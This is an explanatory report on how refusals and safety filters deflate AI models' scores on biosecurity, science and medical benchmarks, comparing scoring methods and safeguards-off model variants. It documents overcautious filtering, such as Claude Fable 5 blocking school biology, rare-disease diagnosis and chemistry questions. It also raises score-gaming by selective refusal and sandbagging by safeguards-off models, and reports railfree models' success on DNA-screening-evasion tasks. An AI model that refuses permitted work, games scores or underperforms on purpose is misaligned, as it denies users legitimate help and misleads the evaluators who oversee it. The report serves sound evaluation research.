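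The pattern is more extreme on Screening Evasion. The experts averaged 0.22, and the four models that refused almost nothing scored between 0.39 and 0.78. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample, so they would score zero, below the experts, if refusals were counted as wrong. Liu and colleagues worded the task so its purpose wasn't obvious, but these three models detected it.

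An all-attempts score can also make a newer model look less capable than an older one, even if it has improved. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing on any of the three tasks and scored 0.96 on Fragment Design and 0.39 on Screening Evasion. The later Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 0.42 and 0, but the main change was that it refused more often.

On the robot task, only GPT-5.4 refused any samples. At a refusal rate of 10%, its score of 0.73 would fall to about 0.66 if refusals counted as zero. How much refusals change a score on ABC-Bench therefore depends on the task as much as on the model.

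### Knowledge questions with the filters off

SecureBio's four sets of knowledge questions need no tools or long runs, so a refusal affects only one answer. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio used them to test a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI turned off its API-level biology filters during these tests, as it confirmed in the model's system card, but the model kept its refusal training.

| Question set | Subject | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 refused | Other models with many refusals |
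|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 322 questions | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% | none | none named |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory uses | 56.2% | none | Claude Opus 4: over half |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work with pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4: over 90%; GPT-5.4: 35% |
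| World-Class Biology (WCB), 96 questions | Knowledge that only a few specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4: about 16% each |

Every model in the last column did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. On WCB, for instance, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%, GPT-5.4 57.2% and GPT-5.2 56.2%. If each refusal had counted as wrong, those scores would have been roughly 53%, 48% and 47%, and GPT-5.5 would have moved from last of the four to second, with about 51%.

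On HPCT, GPT-5.4 refused so often that its all-attempts score would have been only 65% even if every answer it gave had been correct. On the questions it answered, it beat GPT-5.5's 64.7%, so its all-attempts score was between 42% and 65%. Ranking the models on all attempts instead of only answered questions would almost certainly move GPT-5.4 from above GPT-5.5 to below it.

SecureBio draws results with more than 25% refusals as faded points on its charts and adds a warning sign to those with more than 90%, such as Claude Opus 4's result on HPCT.

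Claude Opus 4 declined more than half of the questions on MBCT. These refusals are more surprising because the questions cover ordinary techniques, such as inserting DNA into bacteria or cutting it with enzymes. SecureBio chose these techniques because almost every molecular biology laboratory relies on them. Models can therefore refuse heavily even on tests that aren't about dangerous pathogens.

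GPT-5.5 almost never refused these questions with the filters off, which suggests that the filters, more than the models' own training, caused earlier OpenAI models' refusals. The BioSecBench-Function results fit this explanation, since API-level blocks made up 99.4% of the OpenAI models' refusals there. But GPT-5.5 also differs from GPT-5.4 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the filters' effect. Even with the filters off, GPT-5.5 declined part of the Screening Evasion task and often refused on ABLE, SecureBio's protein-design benchmark.

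Scores are much easier to interpret when a model refuses few questions. GPT-5.5's worst-case range is a single value on VCT and MBCT and a tenth of a point wide on HPCT. It outscored every human expert on these three sets, whatever is assumed about the refused questions, although many experts answered only some of the questions. On WCB, it outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions.

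SecureBio later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, also with the filters off. The model scored about 54% on VCT, 60% on MBCT and 68% on WCB. SecureBio put the WCB score about nine points above GPT-5.5's, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 59%, but it scored 53.2% in the April test. The two GPT-5.5 scores may come from different versions of the model or different ways of running it. OpenAI noted in April that the versions SecureBio tested differed slightly from the one it released. The six-point difference is as large as many of the gaps between scores with and without the refused questions, so comparing scores from two reports can mislead even when neither model refuses much.

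### The case for each score

Wang and colleagues made the answered-only score their main measure for two reasons. First, a refusal does not show whether a model could do the task, so counting it as a failure lowers the score because of the model's safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Second, some of their tasks come from research with both helpful and harmful uses, where refusing can be the right response. Liu and colleagues also left refusals out of their ABC-Bench scores.

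Answered-only scores rate the models that refuse most on the fewest and least comparable tasks. Bhasin and colleagues raise this as the main objection in their work on pathogen surveillance, although they also used such scores there. Opus 4.8 in PI and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, tied for first place with answered-only scores of 50.2%. Opus 4.8 refused 19% of its runs and GPT-5.5 only 8%, so GPT-5.5 gave right answers in 47% of all its runs and Opus 4.8 in 40%. Opus 4.8's score also covered only 83 of the 100 tasks, while an all-attempts score would have covered all 100 for both models.

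Bhasin and colleagues also warned that a model could raise its answered-only score by declining the tasks it is most likely to fail. A model able to solve 50 of 100 tasks could decline 30 of the others and score 71% on the 70 it answered. They found no sign of this in the models they tested. Developers still have an incentive to raise scores this way because they use such results in their publicity, as xAI did in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) for Grok 4.6 on two other LatchBio benchmarks.

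Developers benefit from low scores on hazardous-domain benchmarks, so they may be more tempted to lower scores than to raise them, because every refusal lowers the score under an all-attempts rule, which counts refused questions. A stricter filter, even one installed for good reasons, would make the model look less knowledgeable on the next round of tests.

The all-attempts score can vary less or more between agent programs than the answered-only score, depending on the test. On BioSecBench-Function, most of the differences between programs disappeared once refusals counted as failures, including Opus 4.8's 42-point difference on transmissibility. On the surveillance benchmark, counting refusals as failures tripled the difference between GPT-5.5's scores in the two programs. Its answered-only scores were 45% in PI and 50% in Codex, while its all-attempts scores were 31% and 47%. The difference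 grew because OpenAI's models refused 27% to 29% of runs in PI but only 8% to 9% in Codex. They refused about equally often in both programs on BioSecBench-Function, the sister test, so this effect did not appear there.

The better score to use depends on the decision. A laboratory choosing an agent to analyse outbreak data needs the all-attempts score, because a blocked run is useless to it even if the model knows the answer. Someone estimating the harm a model could do without its safeguards learns more from the answered-only score, if the refusal rate is low. At a refusal rate of 4.9%, as for GPT-5.5 on WCB, the two scores are close enough that either serves both purposes. At 58% or 90%, the answered-only score covers less than half of the test, and the worst-case bounds are too wide to rule out much.

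LatchBio recommends reporting capability and refusal behaviour separately. Publishing the number of correct, incorrect and refused runs for each configuration, as Wang and colleagues did, lets readers calculate both scores and the bounds. These counts do not show how many of the refused questions the model could have answered. Finding that out requires testing a version of the model without safeguards, such as the unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

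## The same model tested with safeguards on and off

Evaluators come closest to measuring score deflation directly when they run the same test on a model with its safeguards on and then off. The two versions have nearly the same knowledge and skill, but only the safeguarded one declines many questions. The score with safeguards off therefore estimates the full-answer score, and subtracting the safeguarded version's all-attempts score from it gives an estimate of the deflation.

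In the invented test, Model Y refused 20 of 100 questions and got 60 right. Suppose a variant of Y with safeguards off got 72 right. The deflation would be 12 points. If the variant did exactly as well as Y on the other 80 questions, Y would have got 12 of the 20 refused questions right with safeguards off. The evaluator doesn't need to guess how hard the refused questions were.

SecureBio calls a model variant with neither filters nor learned refusals "railfree" or "helpful-only". Evaluators can find out which safeguard lowers the scores by testing this variant alongside the released model and a version that lacks only the filters.

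### GPT-6.2 Astra on a task it normally refuses

SecureBio had access to all of these versions when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, starting on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. The versions shared one checkpoint, or saved state of the model. The clearest results come from Advanced Screening Evasion, an agent task on the same subject as ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion.

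| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology filters | Refusal training | Attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | No learned refusals | 0% |
| First filters-off version | Off | Kept | 2.1% |
| Updated filters-off version | Off | Kept | 100% |
| Three production configurations | On | Kept | 100% |

The railfree version, which ran without safeguards, scored 69.8%. In the production configurations, API-level blocks led to a refusal on every attempt, so the score across all attempts would be zero. Refusals therefore lower the score by an estimated 70 points.

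Re-scoring the production runs could not have revealed this loss, because they contain no answered attempts.

GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, scored 72.8% on the same task in its railfree version. With its filters off but its refusal training in place, it refused on every attempt, so refusal training alone lowered its score by up to 72.8 points. The drop would be slightly smaller if any refusal included enough of an answer to earn partial credit.

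These scores measure success on the benchmark, which is only loosely related to real-world success. When the railfree version of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol set its record on screening evasion, SecureBio noted that the model's approach got past certain screening systems but would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to use.

### Why a model without filters can still refuse

A model can still refuse requests with its filters turned off, because its training is unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several safeguards in addition to that training. Classifiers check the two larger models' output as it is generated and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Another system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output, and automated systems also check for unsafe patterns across many conversations.

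GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate refused the screening-evasion task with its biology filters off, so the refusals came from training alone. On ABLE, the protein-design benchmark, the model refused the highest-level planning steps but beat every other model on the tasks it attempted.

The first filters-off version of GPT-6.2 Astra broke this pattern by refusing only 2.1% of attempts. SecureBio called this its most consequential finding and reported it to OpenAI on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated configurations, including a filters-off version that refused every attempt. A tester with access only to the production versions would have seen 100% refusals throughout and could not have known that the filters initially caused nearly all of them.

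These results also show why an evaluator can't always divide the lost points between filters and training. Switching off the filters would have recovered almost the whole loss with the first version's training but nothing with the updated training, because the filters and the updated training were each enough to stop every attempt. A model can therefore score zero with its filters off even though it would score 70% if it didn't refuse.

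The first version refused 2.1% of attempts, but in some of the others it replaced the dangerous sequence in the task with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still transfer to harmful sequences. If the grader marks such an answer wrong, the model loses points without a recorded refusal, so the refusal rate understates the effect of safety training on its score.

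Model-level refusals matter for safety because an attacker may get past a model's filters, or a provider may switch them off for trusted customers. OpenAI switches them off for its biology models, GPT-Rosalind, which it offers only to approved organisations.

When one model is tested with its filters off and another is tested as released, a difference in their results could come from the models, the filters or both. SecureBio had this problem with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer safe ones. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4, but only GPT-5.4 had its filters on. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse after release.

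Even a fully safeguarded model refuses dangerous biology requests at different rates on different tests. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had refused the screening-evasion task outright, even without filters.

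### What the virology scores leave out

On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, four pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 59% to 62%. The first filters-off version scored about 61% on both the original test and VCT-v2, an update that makes shortcuts harder to use. This was about three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%.

SecureBio excluded refused responses from the VCT scores, so the similar scores can't establish that safeguards had almost no effect on the model's performance. A version that refused half of the questions and one that refused none could both score 60%.

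To estimate how much refusals lowered the production version's VCT score, a reader would need to subtract its all-attempts score from the railfree version's score on the full set of questions. The all-attempts score can also be calculated from the production version's refusal rate and answered-only score.

The same figures would also give b, the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it refused. If F is the railfree score, r the production version's refusal rate and a its answered-only score, then

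b = (F − (1 − r)a) / r.

Suppose F is 61%, a is 60% and r is 50%. Then b is 62%, so the refused questions were about as easy for the model as the others. The deflation would be 31 points, close to the re-scoring gap of 30. The answered-only score would then be a good estimate of the model's true ability, even though the model refused half the questions.

The estimate of b becomes unreliable at low refusal rates. If r is 5% and the other figures stay the same, the estimate is 80%, but lowering F by one point changes it to 60%. The deflation changes only from 4 points to 3, so an evaluator can still measure the total loss fairly well without learning much about the refused questions.

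Evidence from an earlier model suggests that refusal training has little effect on VCT scores. With the filters off, GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, so refusals did not lower its score in that run. This is partly because SecureBio wrote VCT to cover virology methods that could serve good or bad purposes, but left out overtly hazardous material. GPT-5.5 did make a refusal statement in every run of one ABLE task, so safety training can affect every run of an agent task without lowering a model's score on a knowledge test.

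The gap between scores with safeguards on and off may be even larger for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose production versions lost their entire score on Advanced Screening Evasion. But the GPT-5.5 result concerns training, not filters, and a production filter could still block VCT questions that the model itself would answer. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on SecureBio's more sensitive test on human pathogens, so refusals could greatly lower scores on knowledge questions.

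### When removing safeguards changes ability

The main limitation of this design is that removing safeguards may change a model's abilities as well as how often it refuses. Switching off an external filter poses little risk of this because the model stays the same, but removing learned refusals means changing the model or using a version without part of its training. Extra training to remove refusals could damage other skills, and a version from before safety training might also be worse at following instructions. Removing safeguards could also improve answers to questions the model didn't refuse, if safety training had made those answers vaguer or more hesitant.

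Any such change goes straight into the estimate. If F is the railfree version's score and T is the full-answer score of the safeguarded model, then

measured difference = true deflation + (F − T).

SecureBio's VCT scores offer a rough check on the size of the last term. The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored within about three points of each other, so their abilities were probably similar, though the comparison is weaker if the versions refused different questions. If removing the safeguards had shifted the screening-evasion score by up to three points in either direction, the true deflation would be between 67 and 73 points. An error of that size hardly matters when refusals eliminate the entire score, but it could account for all of a two-point difference on another test.

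The three-point spread is also larger than the uncertainty from repeating the test. SecureBio reported an uncertainty of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on VCT, based on at least ten repeats. The spread among the GPT-6.2 Astra versions may therefore reflect real differences in ability, in the settings used or in the questions they answered. It is about as large as the model's improvement over GPT-6 Astra, so whether a new model appears to have improved could depend on which version is used.

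A model with its safeguards off might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raised this concern about OpenAI's own biology results. Scores had fallen slightly on the tests for OpenAI's "High" level of risk and risen slightly overall on those for the "Critical" level. Mowshowitz offered no evidence of sandbagging in these tests, and said the concern came more from a general worry about sandbagging than from the scores. If a model did underperform deliberately, removing its refusals would not reveal it. The safeguards-off score would be too low, and so would the estimate of how much refusals lower the model's score.

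### Developers' own comparisons

Developers have both versions of their models, so they can make this comparison more easily than anyone else. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model reported biology tests from before and after the company applied its safety measures. More recent documents contain related comparisons, but the tests being compared often differ in more than the safeguards.

OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, by training GPT-5.5 further on biology data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI vets customers and monitors their use instead of running an automated filter that blocks the model's answers in real time.

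On Labwork Bench, a private test of how changes to a laboratory procedure affect its outcome, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The 7.4-point difference could come from better knowledge, greater willingness to answer, or both. To separate these causes, OpenAI would need either refusal rates for both models or a third model with the extra biology training but GPT-5.5's usual refusals. Knowledge seems the more likely cause, because Labwork Bench measures help with ordinary research.

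The results on OpenAI's risk tests are more informative. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of six biology and chemistry tests, but scored lower on a multiple-response virology test built from SecureBio questions. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, so greater willingness to answer was the main change that could have raised its score there. The lower score fits with the finding that GPT-5.5 refused no questions on VCT, since a model that already answers everything gains nothing from being more willing. It isn't proof, because the extra training in other parts of biology could have made the model worse at virology and hidden a small gain.

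OpenAI also used a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra for a test without a fixed set of questions. According to the company's account, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), two leading experts in pandemic science gave the model short, open-ended prompts to see whether it would produce sensitive information about biological threats. They concluded that it was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. A released model could get the same result because it refused to answer. The railfree version largely rules out this explanation, so the result is better evidence of a real limit in the model's ability, although two experts' judgement is much less precise than a benchmark score.

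Safeguards can also change between testing and release. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to trick into unsafe answers. Between the two filters-off versions that SecureBio received, the refusal rate rose from 2.1% to 100% within two weeks. A score measured with safeguards on may therefore not apply to later versions of the model.

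Differences in reporting make it harder to combine results from several developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked developers' reports against STREAM, a set of criteria for describing such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory-protocol test and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Developers also reported the same benchmarks, such as VCT, in different ways. A safeguards-on score from one report and a safeguards-off score from another may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to refusal.

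### Who can test both versions

Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a safeguards-off variant, and the terms vary. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with safeguards off. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its published account. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information before it publishes, but does not let them hide unfavourable results. It also withholds details that it judges hazardous. These arrangements affect whether the public sees the scores and refusal rates that could be used to calculate how much refusals lowered a model's score.

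An evaluator may also have a good reason to test only one version of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could break into a realistic company network without human help, so it switched off their cybersecurity safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use. Testing without safeguards was enough to answer AISI's question, but measuring how much the safeguards lower the models' scores would take a second set of runs with them on.

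Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Running a benchmark on both, with the same agent program and settings, would show how many points Fable 5's safeguards take off its score. But most outside testers have no access to Mythos 5 and can run only Fable 5.

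## Claude Fable 5 on science exams

Outside testers encountered Fable 5's safeguards as soon as Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. The new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. The filters therefore also stopped questions from ordinary science exams. Evaluators could score the same runs with and without Opus 4.8's answers, so these exams show clearly how refusals affect a score, even though they aren't hazardous-domain benchmarks.

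### How evaluators scored it

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the API refused often, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, so the company had Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. This mainly affected GPQA Diamond, MMLU Pro (a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU), MMMU (academic questions with images) and a programming test. Vals AI published a second set of scores in which every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

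Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before its release, published only scores that included the fallback answers. Opus 4.8 gave the fallback answer on about 8% of tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and most of those tasks were science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, the rate was 9%. Fable 5 still scored 53%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested.

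Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, used logs to separate the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Its pass rate over both groups of tasks was 22.0%.

### GPQA Diamond, question by question

Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when a fallback model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. These scores rank second and 94th on Vals AI's leaderboard. The test has 198 questions, so the scores can be converted into numbers of correct answers. Two other scores help to interpret these results. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) gives the fallback model's own score, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives one for Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards.

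| What answered the questions | Tested by | Score | Right answers out of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, refusals counted as wrong | Vals AI | 55.56% | 110 |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as fallback | Vals AI | 93.18% | 184.5 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | Vals AI | 92.42% | 183 |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 94.1% | about 186 |

The fall of 37.6 points equals 74.5 questions, the ones that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. The half question suggests that Vals AI averaged several runs. Fable 5 must have refused at least that many questions. It can't have refused more than 88, because it answered the other 110 correctly itself, so its refusal rate was between 38% and 44%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the refused questions as on the whole test, Fable 5 refused about 81.

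Each question has a subject label, and Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a ready-made version of the test, lets users filter by it. The test has 19 biology questions, 93 chemistry questions and 86 physics questions. Even if Fable 5 had refused every biology question, that would explain only a quarter of the loss. At least 55 of the refused questions came from the other two subjects, almost certainly from chemistry, since the filter was not meant to block physics. Fable 5 therefore lost far more points on this exam in chemistry than in biology, although people often described the safeguard as a biology filter.

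The filter didn't block every biology and chemistry question. Fable 5 got 110 questions right, and at most 86 of those could have been physics, so at least 24 were biology or chemistry. If the filter let all of the physics through, it blocked between 67% and 79% of the biology and chemistry questions. That agrees with Anthropic's description of a fallback on "most requests" in those fields.

The Mythos 5 result provides an estimate of 94.1 for the full-answer score, which puts the deflation at about 38.5 points (94.1 minus 55.6). It also implies that the model would have got at least 87% of the refused questions right with its safeguards off, so those questions were not especially hard for it, and refusals account for nearly all the points Fable 5 lost. The estimate combines two testers' runs, which may have used different settings, but Vals AI put the uncertainty of its own fallback score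 at about two points, far too little to change the conclusion.

### Why a fallback score is not the model's own

About 40% of the right answers behind the score of 93.18% came from Opus 4.8. In general, if Fable 5 refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, and the substitute gets a share c of the refused questions right, then

fallback score = (1 − r)a + rc.

The full-answer score replaces c with b, Fable 5's own accuracy on the refused questions, so the two scores differ by r(b − c). On GPQA Diamond the difference is probably about a point, because Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both score well above 90%. The fallback score closely reflects Fable 5's own ability there only because the exam is too easy to separate the two models. Anthropic considers the exam saturated and plans to stop reporting results on it.

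Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are further apart on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 59.0% and 49.8% in Anthropic's own runs without tools. If that difference held on the 9% of questions that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8, the fallback lowered Fable 5's score by just under one point. Most of the gap between the 53% that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5 and Anthropic's 59.0% for Mythos 5 must therefore have another cause. Different test conditions probably explain much of it, since Artificial Analysis also scored Opus 4.8 about four points lower than Anthropic did.

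Counting the refusals as wrong would have lowered Fable 5's score more, to between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of the refused questions Opus 4.8 got right. If Opus 4.8 answered them with its usual accuracy of about 46%, Fable 5 would have scored about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8. In the worst case, Fable 5 would have fallen behind, and its first place would have depended on Opus 4.8's answers.

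The error can be much larger on a benchmark that covers a hazardous subject. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the questions, and Fable 5 could answer 80% of them but the substitute only 50%. The fallback score would then be 27 points too low. If the filter stopped every question, the score would be that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that Fable 5's scores are similar to those of Opus 4.8 wherever the filters act. A fallback score therefore probably understates what Fable 5 knows about a dangerous subject.

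### What an average hides

The GPQA score fell by 37.6 points, but Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The index covers economically useful work such as finance, law and programming, where the filters seldom acted. It evidently gives GPQA little or no weight, since the same fall would lower an average of ten equally weighted tests by 3.8 points. A reader who saw only the two index scores would therefore conclude that refusals hardly mattered.

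The average score on a single exam can hide the loss in the same way. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) reports the plain average of 14 subject scores. Fable 5 scored 91.50% with fallback. If it scored about that in every subject, refusing every biology question would have lowered the average by 6.5 points, to 85.0%. Refusing the health questions as well would have lowered it to 78.4%.

A reader who saw only the overall score of 85.0% could not tell that one subject had dropped to zero while the other 13 had stayed the same. The score looks like that of a model that is slightly worse at everything. It would have ranked about 60th of 138 on the September 2026 leaderboard, among models that answer biology questions normally. Readers would need the score or the number of refusals for each subject to see the drop.

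Vals AI's prompt format may also have increased refusals. It puts five worked examples from the same subject before each question, so a biology prompt contains six biology questions, any of which could trigger a filter that reads the whole prompt.

Anthropic reported that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this figure is also an average across all uses. The filters could block nearly all biology requests and still stay below 5%, because most people use the model for other things.

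### Medical exams without a fallback

Okonkwo and colleagues also ran Fable 5 on seven biomedical tests besides MedQA without a fallback. The table gives their results for the four text-only tests. Its last column shows the best score among Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, three models that refused almost nothing.

| Test | Questions | Refused | All-attempts score | Answered-only score | Best other model |
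|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical licensing | 1,273 | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |
| RareBench, rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.4% | too few answers | 27.7% |

On MedQA and PubMedQA, Fable 5's all-attempts scores are 10 to 15 points lower than those of the two older Claude models. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute this gap to counting refusals as wrong answers, and conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats every other model on the questions it answers. The evidence for this is strongest on MedXpertQA, where Fable 5 leads even with every refusal counted as wrong. On PubMedQA, its full-answer score could be anywhere between 65% and 85%, so its lead is likely but not certain. On MedQA, that score could be at most about 97%, and Fable 5 would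 have had to get nearly all of the refused questions right to beat GPT-5.

In RareBench, a model must give a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Fable 5 gave a usable answer in only six cases, so its score does not measure how well it can diagnose. Many of the cases it refused were inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious connection to weapons.

Fable 5 was logged as the model in all 1,945 refusals across the eight tests. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API, where the fallback that Anthropic had described is off by default, but they took the log entries as a departure from that fallback. On MedXpertQA, 39 of the 305 refusals contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the filter had stopped Fable 5 partway through an answer rather than blocking the incoming question.

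### A test of 120 ordinary questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small experiment on the website seconds0, tested which school and university subjects set off the filter. It gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects, one at a time through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. Opus 4.8 received the same questions and answered all 120.

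| MMLU subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The filter blocked 43 questions, or 36%. One was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to replenish a store of energy after hard exercise. The experiment recorded whether Fable 5 answered but not whether it was right, so it can't show how many points the blocks would take off its score.

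The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, half of which were in biology, chemistry or medicine. It is not an estimate for the whole of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The rates for individual subjects are also rough. With 15 questions, a rate of 73% in virology is compatible with a true rate of about 48% to 89%, and zero blocks in computer security is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%.

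The page highlights that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology. The difference comes from four unblocked questions, all in virology. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, all four would fall in virology about one time in 20, so the difference could be due to chance. The results do support the more modest conclusion that the filter barely distinguished basic schoolwork from a subject much closer to what it was meant to block. A high refusal rate on a biology test therefore did not mean that the test contained anything hazardous.

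The chemistry result also fits the GPQA scores. If Fable 5 refused all 19 biology questions on GPQA Diamond and no physics questions, it must have refused between 60% and 74% of the chemistry questions. It refused 60% in the small test, although 15 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

The lack of blocks in computer security seems to conflict with the nearly 100% that Vals AI reported for cybersecurity. The most likely reason is that MMLU tests concepts, while the cybersecurity filter is meant to block practical work such as finding and exploiting flaws.

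According to the page, its figures describe one moment and may differ in a later test. The results also depend on how the model is accessed. Claude Code was supposed to switch automatically to Opus 4.8 for blocked questions, but in this experiment it returned an error for each one.

### Why Anthropic blocked so much, and what it changed

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. With Fable 5 it was no longer certain that this was enough, because it worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

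A filter that separates such work from harmless biology takes time to build, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 without waiting for one. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, acknowledged at the launch that the filters would block some harmless requests. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, arguing that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

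This answers a question that Okonkwo and colleagues left open. They could not tell whether the documented filter was acting far outside its purpose or an undisclosed safeguard was responsible, because rare childhood diseases and basic physiology looked nothing like Anthropic's example of virus design. A filter that Anthropic deliberately set to catch nearly all biology would produce the pattern they saw.

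On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the filter. It had rewritten the rules for what to block, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a substitute model, which was Claude Opus 5 by that date. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, and said that cybersecurity interventions per session fell by roughly 60% for some users.

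The 85% figure can't be applied directly to the June scores because it describes requests from users, which concern their own health far more often than exam questions do. It also concerns biology, while most of the loss on GPQA Diamond probably came from chemistry. Still, an evaluator who repeated the medical exams after August would expect higher all-attempts scores from Fable 5, even though the model had not changed. Scores on hazardous-domain benchmarks would rise much less, because those benchmarks mostly cover subjects that Anthropic still blocks.

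LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 still refused many biology tasks, including harmless ones. Vals AI again needed substitute models for tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives an overall index of 67.87% with the substitutes' help and 66.85% when every task they assisted counts as a failure.

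## Cybersecurity and chemistry tests

The subject of a cybersecurity or programming test was a poor predictor of how often Claude Fable 5 refused its tasks. The model refused every task on a test about rebuilding ordinary software, but none on a test made up entirely of security flaws.

Most of these counts come from companies with a commercial interest. Anthropic published the figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks at a command line, and for ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get exploiting known flaws in a browser component. A wide gap between its two models helps the company's marketing because it makes Mythos 5 look skilled and Fable 5 look safe. The count for tasks on repairing security flaws comes from Compagna's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a blog post from Endor Labs, which sells software security tools.

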